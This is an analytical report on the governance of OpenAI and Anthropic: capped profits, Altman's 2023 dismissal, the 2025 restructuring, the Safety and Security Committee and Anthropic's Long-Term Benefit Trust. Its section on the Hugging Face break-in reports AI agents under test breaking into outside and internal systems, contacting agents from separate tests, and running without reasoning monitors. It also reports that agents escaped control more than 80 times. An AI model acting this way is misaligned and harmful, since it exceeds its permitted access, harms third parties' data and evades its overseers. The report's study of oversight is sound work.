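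The cap changes investors' incentives when a gamble could pay far more than the cap allows them to keep. Suppose a careful plan is certain to pay $800 billion, while a reckless one has a 25% chance of paying $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. Uncapped shareholders would do better on average with the reckless plan, which is worth $1.25 trillion. Investors who can keep only the first $1 trillion would expect $250 billion from it, so they would choose the careful plan. The cap therefore discourages investors from making the kind of bet that worries people about AGI. But it gives the nonprofit a reason to gamble, because the nonprofit would get nothing from the careful plan and $1 trillion on average from the reckless one. The design works only if the nonprofit's directors care more about the mission than about the nonprofit's money.

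None of this had much bearing on the decisions to launch a chatbot in 2022 and to start charging for it in 2023. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in notes at the time that the goal people in the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had called that goal important for continued investment from Microsoft.

### The board dismisses Altman

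Any day-to-day restraint that the cap did not provide had to come from the nonprofit's board. By 2023 the board had six members. Altman and Brockman ran the company, Sutskever was its chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came from outside. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. They gave little public explanation beyond the charge that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

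The four board members who removed Altman did not legally need anyone's permission. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. As its designers had promised, the capped-profit structure let people with a duty to the mission remove the head of the business without consulting its investors.

But the four directors could not keep the staff. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned on the first evening, and by Scott's account a "whole horde" of employees promised to follow. On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, ready to register when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that taking in the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, including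 matching their pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned. Employees who resign normally lose such shares, which is one of the few things that discourages people who can work anywhere from leaving. Microsoft's offer removed that deterrent, and almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

The directors had few alternatives. They talked to Anthropic about a merger that might have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of both companies. Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", Drew reported in The Information. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called practical obstacles. He named Toner as the director who suggested the idea, and she publicly disputed his account, according to Marketing AI Institute. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back.

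Besides offering jobs, Microsoft had influence over who would sit on the new board. While Altman negotiated his return, he discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Nadella replied "No" to one, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that OpenAI's people had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. That is true, but Altman was negotiating with the directors while Microsoft held open a job for him and everyone who worked for him. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later joined the board.

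#### What the witnesses said in 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had abandoned a charity's mission in order to enrich its insiders. Several of the people involved testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026. Their testimony is more useful for understanding how the board lost control than for judging whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

McCauley's testimony suggests that the board was in trouble well before that November. In a video deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she had joined in 2018 believing OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and she had come to doubt what the chief executive told the board. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. They also testified that in 2023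 Altman had wrongly told colleagues that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new model. The model caused no safety problems, but the board could hardly use its power to insist on a review if it could not find out whether one had taken place.

Sutskever had collected his own evidence against Altman in a 52-page document. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on LessWrong, he says the outside directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, he told the jury that Altman set executives against one another, and that this was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. But he had soon regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings".

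Nadella blamed the directors. He said they had never given him a reason for the dismissal, and he thought of them as "amateur city". The American Bazaar reported that he had feared the staff would leave together, which would have hurt both companies. His account is the best alternative to the view that money defeated the board. Had the directors shown staff some of what was in Sutskever's document, more employees might have stayed, and winning over even half of them would have made the board's position much stronger. The directors did not try this, so we cannot know whether it would have worked. But even a more competent board would have had to win over employees whose shares were at risk while a rich company offered to cover their losses.

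Musk's lawyers played a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman conceded much of this. He said the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the clip, Altman added that the old board had in fact fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Every step was lawful, and the nonprofit never gave up its formal control. But two of the four directors who had dismissed him, Toner and McCauley, resigned after his return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

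The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 after deliberating for two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors found he had sued too late, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. The judge agreed.

### The plan to remove the nonprofit's control

In September 2024, less than a year after the crisis, news broke that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board. On 27 December OpenAI announced that it would end the capped-profit structure, a project known internally as Watershed. The for-profit business would no longer answer to the nonprofit, and OpenAI said the nonprofit would become "sustainable".

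Altman wrote in May 2025 that a complex capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did. His argument has some merit, because a company with several strong rivals is less likely to earn the sort of fortune that a 100-fold cap was meant to share. But investors pressed hard to remove the caps, and they would have gained little from this if the caps were unlikely to limit their returns. They probably had the later, lower caps in mind.

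By 2025, even OpenAI's first investors were getting close to their limit of a 100-fold return, which had seemed fanciful in 2019. One participant in a forum discussion of *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reasoned that they had already reached it if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, since it was valued at $300 billion in 2025. This overstates their return, because OpenAI had since sold stakes to many new investors, and each sale reduced the early investors' share of the company.

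The money OpenAI was raising came with deadlines. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in the two latest rounds could claw back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control in time. But SoftBank's terms concerned how OpenAI divided its profits, not who controlled the board, and they put at stake up to $20 billion that SoftBank had not yet paid. The $26.6 billion probably includes that sum. If so, most of it was money OpenAI might never receive, and OpenAI would have had to return much less.

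#### The objections

Critics objected first to the nonprofit's loss of control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reminded officials that OpenAI had adopted the 2019 safeguards so that raising capital would not displace its charitable purpose. The main safeguard was the nonprofit's control, without which the business would have become a public benefit corporation with no guardian for its mission. Altman's dismissal had shown how weak that control could be in practice, but this is a better reason to strengthen it than to give it up.

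They also objected to the price. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the Midas Project, a group critical of OpenAI, which argued that under the caps the nonprofit already had a claim to the vast majority of the company's future cash. Altman had once said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have it all. Mowshowitz does not take the largest forecasts seriously, but he thinks most of OpenAI's potential profits come from scenarios in which it makes more than $1 trillion.

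Whether a 26% stake is a fair exchange for the caps depends on how likely those futures are. If the company in the simplified model will eventually pay out either $500 billion or $10 trillion, and the chance of $10 trillion is 2%, the nonprofit's claim above the cap and a 26% stake are each worth about $180 billion on average. If the chance is 10%, the claim is worth $900 billion and the stake only about $380 billion. An investor who doubts that AGI will bring in trillions could think the nonprofit got a bargain. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make, because it raises money by telling investors how much AGI might be worth.

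David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, made a narrower criticism. In his opinion, the nonprofit gave others a great deal of value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring, without properly working out what it was getting in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. He relied on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, and he did not try to value OpenAI's technology himself. But he also objected to how the board arrived at the stake, and the stake's size does not show that the board did so properly.

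#### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Delaware's attorney general implied that she had influenced the decision. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati) says the decision made business sense because it spared OpenAI a potentially long conflict with her. She enforces the duties of the nonprofit's directors, so they could not easily have restructured OpenAI against her wishes.

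After the reversal, OpenAI still planned to turn the business into a PBC and replace investors' capped shares of profit with ordinary, uncapped stock. The investors accepted this plan. SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit still appointed the board, so its investment had depended on ending the caps, not on ending the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI also had to make concessions to win Microsoft's consent. Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board, but the approval rights it had obtained in 2019 covered the conversion, as one of its executives, Michael Wetter, confirmed in a deposition. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The two companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment had diluted to 27% by the time the deal closed on 28 October 2025. Microsoft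 gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. The conversion also removed the limit on Microsoft's returns, which Hood had found undemanding in 2019.

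## Does OpenAI's nonprofit still control its safety decisions?

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has the legal power to overrule the business on safety, and it has delayed new models. But there is little public evidence that it controls how the business trains and tests models before release, and OpenAI's most serious known safety failure happened during testing.

Many of the Foundation's powers come from the restructuring agreements, the commitments OpenAI made in October 2025 so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its conversion. California's agreement is a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection on similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025) listed those terms in *AG Jennings completes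 review of OpenAI recapitalization*.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation owns a special class of shares, called Class N, in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. As long as the Foundation keeps these shares, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that carry a vote on who becomes a director.

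Ordinary shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If the Foundation voted its 26% stake against them, they would need about 90% of the remaining shares, so Microsoft could block the attempt on its own. The Foundation would choose the replacement for any director they removed. Investors could therefore gradually remove directors, but they could not quickly take over the board.

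The Foundation could lose control more easily by giving it up. Under the California agreement, its board may relinquish the Class N shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but he cannot veto the change and would have to ask a court to stop it.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance several interests, but OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". For example, if a three-month delay would lose the company $2 billion in profit, directors following this rule would have to ignore the loss and consider only whether waiting was better for humanity.

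The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and releasing models. The committee can require safeguards and halt releases. OpenAI Group had to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On paper, then, the committee could change how the company tests even a model it never plans to sell.

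The restructuring also ended the caps on investors' profits and gave the Foundation a warrant in addition to its 26% stake. The warrant entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, equivalent to about 17% a year over the full period. A tax filing valued the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

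Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. For most of the 15 years, a few months' delay would hardly affect the warrant. But if the deadline were close and the share price just short of the target, a delay could cost the Foundation the whole warrant. The Foundation's own committee would decide whether to order that delay.

#### What counts as safety

The California agreement does not define "safety and security". It says the phrase includes whatever the SSC decides, but it describes the committee's authority by referring to a September 2024 board resolution and "current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

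Releasing a model that has failed a hazard test is clearly a safety decision. It is less clear whether training models faster, giving safety researchers less computing power, or lobbying against a safety law also counts as one. Directors may give shareholders' returns whatever weight they like in a business decision, but may not consider them at all in a safety decision. Directors under commercial pressure therefore have a strong reason to define safety decisions narrowly, and outsiders cannot check how they define them.

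Critics have also focused on the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. American nonprofits describe their mission each year on a tax form, and the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a nonprofit deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's wording in nine filings. The last change removed "safely", leaving no reference to safety.

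The tax form's shorter wording matters less than it seems, because the form does not set the directors' duties. The California agreement ties both the Foundation and OpenAI Group to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. Jennings's office describes that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The shorter wording could still influence how directors think about their job. For example, someone who wanted to release a risky model early could argue that humanity benefits most from having it soon.

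### How the Foundation has used its powers

Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from Musk's lawsuit. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, testified in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

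Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, accepts this as evidence that the committee can use its power. But OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee asked for the delays or why. Delaying a minor model by a week would barely affect the business, while delaying the company's best model by three months would test the committee's power. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything that would hurt the business much.

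#### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only exception. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find another director who would serve only the Foundation, and on 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, says the appointment was the bare minimum and looks like a public relations move, because it came during the uproar over the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but Christiano's knowledge of AI safety is useful to the Foundation either way.

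The overlap between the nonprofit and company boards extends to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI had named four members of the committee. Kolter, one of the four, was then the only nonprofit director not on the company's board, so the other three must have sat on both boards. When the committee reviews a release, most of its members may already have discussed it as company directors.

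Having the same people on the Foundation's board and the company's board has some advantages. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had struggled to find out what the company was doing, and people who sit on both boards should hear more. They also have the same duty in both roles on safety matters, because neither board may put shareholders first. The overlap is a problem when somebody has to decide whether a question is about safety or business, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board and would be reviewing their own decision.

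Some directors also have their own business interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that buy from OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California agreement. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies.

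The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* warns that the Foundation could be too strong, since guardians with no duty to investors could wreck the company. It argues that dismissing Altman nearly wiped out the investors and may have made OpenAI less safe, and that the restructuring did little to prevent a repeat. That is a fair warning about the Foundation's legal powers. But nine directors who also run the business are unlikely to use those powers recklessly against it, and are also less likely to use them when they should.

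#### A committee without staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away its money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group "ensures safety".

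If the committee has no researchers of its own, it is because the Foundation has not insisted on them, which it could do at any time. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group must supply the staff, technology and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. Without its own researchers, the committee has to rely on the people it oversees to explain what their tests show.

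### Two safety frameworks

OpenAI's risk thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's frontier AI safety law (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain called the new policy a watered-down version of the first.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
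| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those OpenAI releases and those it uses internally | Mostly those it releases |
| If a model reaches a "critical" level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the risks and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such role for the group |
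| Penalties under SB 53 for breaking it | Not directly | Yes |

OpenAI's stricter promises are mostly voluntary, while its legally enforceable ones are looser and largely leave out models it is still testing. OpenAI has not withdrawn the older framework, though, and any company would be careful about which promises it exposes to fines.

The older framework was also incomplete. It did not say what safeguards a model at the critical level would need, because OpenAI meant to add them before any model got there. In August 2026, OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its Astra model might have critical abilities in hacking. It paused some of Astra's training and testing, and announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. OpenAI did stop some work, as its framework required, but it had to decide during the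 pause what would make Astra safe.

By mid-September OpenAI had released Astra models. Forlini reported a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

When thresholds are weak, safety depends more on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release that the thresholds allow. To do so, its part-time members would have to notice a danger that OpenAI's full-time staff had missed or accepted.

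### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. (Agents carry out tasks with little human direction.) About 700 took part over two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that they had gained access to five customer datasets. The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI had several warnings, which Not For Private Gain pieced together from the company's technical report, a conference talk and press coverage.

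| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | A team noticed that agents from separate tests were in contact with one another | Nobody understood why this mattered |
| 27 June | Staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | The company patched the server |
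| 7 July | The fault appeared to be fixed | The company resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack | OpenAI then worked out that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | Its models had caused the break-in | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI also runs monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

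The mission-only rule was meant for decisions like the one to resume testing on 7 July, but it binds directors, and there is no evidence that any director knew about the problem. OpenAI's staff made the key decisions, and they may not have considered shareholders, since pausing one evaluation for a fortnight would have cost far less than postponing a major release. The staff seem to have misjudged the danger, and a rule about directors' motives does little to correct that.

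California's attorney general takes a harsher view in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The two explanations are compatible, because people who work fast have less time to ask why separate agents are in contact. If the attorney general is right about the culture, the Foundation's directors share the blame, because they appoint the directors who choose the company's managers.

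#### What the safety committee did

OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation into the break-in. Nothing else about the committee's involvement is public, including whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it had the authority to require monitoring on every test of a model with advanced hacking skills.

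The committee's right to information is weaker than its right to intervene. As chair, Kolter may attend meetings of OpenAI Group's board and is entitled to whatever safety information that board receives. If managers did not tell the board about the events of June, this right would not have helped him learn of them. The agreements do not require staff to report such incidents directly to the committee, though its unpublished contract with the company might.

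Afterwards, OpenAI isolated its testing environments better, restricted their internet access and added monitoring. It published a detailed technical report on 26 August, set up a process for disclosing further incidents in September, and by November had invited outside assessors into the company, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These reforms are useful, but OpenAI has not said whether the SSC ordered any of them. Managers facing bad publicity and a state investigation would have had good reason to make them without an order.

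Anthropic and Meta also found that models they were testing had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission, although Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as arguably the most serious. The break-in is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's structure made it more careless than its rivals, but it suggests that a strong committee at the top of a company does not by itself make the company's tests safe.

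### Does the benefit corporation work backwards at OpenAI?

Andrew Goldblatt, of UCLA, thinks the problem is in the legal form itself. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract LexBlog carries, he argues that Delaware's lawmakers designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose. OpenAI went the other way, starting with a public purpose and using the form to make profit legitimate. He says this turns three features of the law against the mission:

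- The law protects directors who depart from what the company would otherwise pursue. In an ordinary business, that protects directors who give up profit for the public's sake. At OpenAI, which started from a mission, it protects directors who give up some of the mission for profit.
- The exemption from damages for careless decisions covers, in Goldblatt's view, the very decisions that a mission-controlled company most needs to police.
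- OpenAI's mission is so broad that, once profit is also a proper aim, a court has no standard for judging how directors balanced the two.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Goldblatt directly. Its general defence is Taylor's claim that the restructured company has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Goldblatt could accept much of that, since he calls OpenAI's design the most elaborate in the field and says it creates real friction. His objection is that it "fires on the wrong triggers".

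The mission-only rule is a good reply to Goldblatt's first point, but only on safety questions. Directors are not allowed to consider profit on those questions, so they do no balancing that the law could protect. His argument is much stronger for everything else the company does, such as setting prices, lobbying, and deciding who gets to use its models. How much of OpenAI his criticism covers therefore depends on the meaning of "safety and security", which is undefined.

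His point about damages is partly right. A director who knowingly put returns first when deciding a safety question would probably be acting in bad faith, which a company cannot excuse. A court could also order directors to change course without making them pay damages. But a director who never asked how the company supervised its tests would probably owe nothing, and after July 2026 this kind of neglect looks like the more realistic danger.

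The hardest objection to answer is that there is no standard for judging whether a decision serves the mission. If, as Taylor argues, the company's success pays for good works, then almost any profitable decision serves the mission. The Preparedness Framework could give a court a firmer standard, but OpenAI writes it and can change it.

Kolter's testimony is evidence that the structure has some effect, but it also fits Goldblatt's narrower claim fairly well. The committee delayed models at pre-release review, which is a formal checkpoint. Goldblatt worries mainly about steady commercial pressure that never reaches a checkpoint, and the decisions that led to the break-in were spread over two months of ordinary work.

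Goldblatt also worries about pressure from governments. In February 2026 Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, with the more elaborate structure, "did not visibly resist". Goldblatt concludes that the conviction of a company's leaders mattered more than its legal form. One dispute is too little evidence for that, particularly because Anthropic's founders both designed its structure and run the company, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Not For Private Gain has asked whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee even reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

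Goldblatt still sees some value in such structures because he thinks they make failures visible and let outsiders respond. That is too generous to OpenAI. The public learned about the attack from Hugging Face, and about the committee's two formal delays from a lawsuit. The Foundation will have to publish more of what it knows for OpenAI's structure to make failures visible.

### Who can enforce the agreements?

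The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main enforcers. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the business must be available to meet it every quarter.

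But the agreement sets no penalty for breaking it. A judge would have to decide any damages and what else OpenAI should do about a breach. Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties, so a member of the public who thought OpenAI had broken the agreement probably could not sue.

As a large shareholder, the Foundation could also sue directors on OpenAI Group's behalf for considering profit in a safety decision. But the Foundation's board would have to approve the lawsuit, and nine of its 11 members would be among the directors being sued.

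Private donors have had no more success in holding OpenAI to its original mission. The best-known attempt, Musk's lawsuit, failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity, and it gives future plaintiffs no ruling to build on.

#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in. He accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

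Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. A judge could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

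OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable, but it does not answer the accusation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

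Bonta based the suit on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the restructuring agreement. He has not explained this choice, but it has practical advantages. The unfair-competition law carries penalties, and he does not have to show what "safety and security" means or what the Foundation's directors were thinking. He could have used the same laws against a company with no mission. In November four advocacy groups also sued under the unfair-competition law, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed Not For Private Gain's review.

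In the agreement, OpenAI promised Bonta's office "timely information about its operations", which was supposed to give him a better view of the company than he would have of an ordinary business. But in his complaint, he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, a year of regular meetings had not given him enough information to do without subpoenas.

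### The missing report and the planned share sale

OpenAI Group also promised to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, which is one of the few promises that outsiders can check. By early December 2026, 13 months after the restructuring, it had apparently not published the first one. The agreement does not name a due date, so OpenAI could say that it is still preparing the report, but a gap of more than a year is hard to reconcile with "at least annually".

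Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what it treats as a safety decision, when the SSC has used its powers, and what the committee knew before the break-in. OpenAI could answer most of this by publishing documents it already has.

Investors may get some of these answers first. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (Associated Press, 2026). Within days, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating how the company handled users' safety and data. A company that lists its shares must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. OpenAI would have to explain who controls the company and might also have to describe the SSC's contract.

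A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to let new shareholders vote on appointing directors. It would become only slightly easier for other shareholders to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If new investors bought a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 23%, and removal would require 87% of the shares it doesn't own, instead of 90%. The Foundation's board could still agree to weaker terms to please investors, which is why Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive.

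A stock market listing would also let much smaller shareholders sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. The clause's vague wording could help a cautious board. If the directors had treated a delay as a safety decision, an investor who objected would have a weak case, because the directors would have been forbidden to consider the investor's returns. An investor who thought the board reckless could use the same clause to argue that the directors had wrongly considered returns.

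However, commercial pressure on OpenAI would grow once its shares traded publicly. Employees could sell their shares on any trading day, and everyone at the company would see how far the price fell when the SSC delayed a model. The committee met no pushback over its two formal requests, but it made them while OpenAI was still private.

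## Can a trust with no financial stake hold Anthropic to its mission?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can stop outside investors from taking over the company, but it is much weaker against the company's seven founders. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the founders gained a majority of the general shareholder votes. If they and the staff act together, they can probably keep the trust from getting the board majority it would need to overrule them.

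Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the business, so they lose no money by waiting.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic wanted its directors to give proper weight to the public's interests in the few decisions that would matter far beyond the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that, at the close of a funding round, the company created Class T, a class of voting stock that only the trust may hold.

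The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

Anthropic must also warn the trustees before certain major steps. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. The trustees cannot veto these steps themselves, but a warning gives them time to act through the directors they elect.

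The five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so shareholders cannot simply vote one out. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the 2023 description of who can go to court to enforce the trust agreement. The company can, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trustees may have to restrain the same company and investors that can sue them. The description mentions no right to sue for a member of the public who thinks the trustees are too lenient.

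### Who the trustees and directors are

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Lichtenberg lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October 2026.

Turnover among the trustees has been high. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms by the time Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining, and Cuéllar had left by October. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served for less than six months when the shares began trading.

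In describing the trust, Anthropic promises expertise in AI safety, but none of the four trustees is best known for work on it. Bernanke won his Nobel prize for research on banks in financial crises, which gives him useful knowledge of institutions whose failure hurts people outside them. But trustees who cannot judge a model's dangers themselves still have to rely on advisers or the company's staff, much as OpenAI's part-time safety committee does.

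The board looked like this in late October 2026:

| Director | Background | Who filled the seat before the listing | Who fills it now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Empty seat | | The trust | The trust |
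| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common shareholders | The founders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president, who chairs the board | Common shareholders | The founders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders | The founders |

The seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. The trust's appointees had gained a majority only a few weeks earlier, when Narasimhan joined in April. Without a fourth appointee, they could at best tie the other directors three–three. Under the charter that loops examined in early October, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. The trust therefore went at least five months without the board majority it was entitled to.

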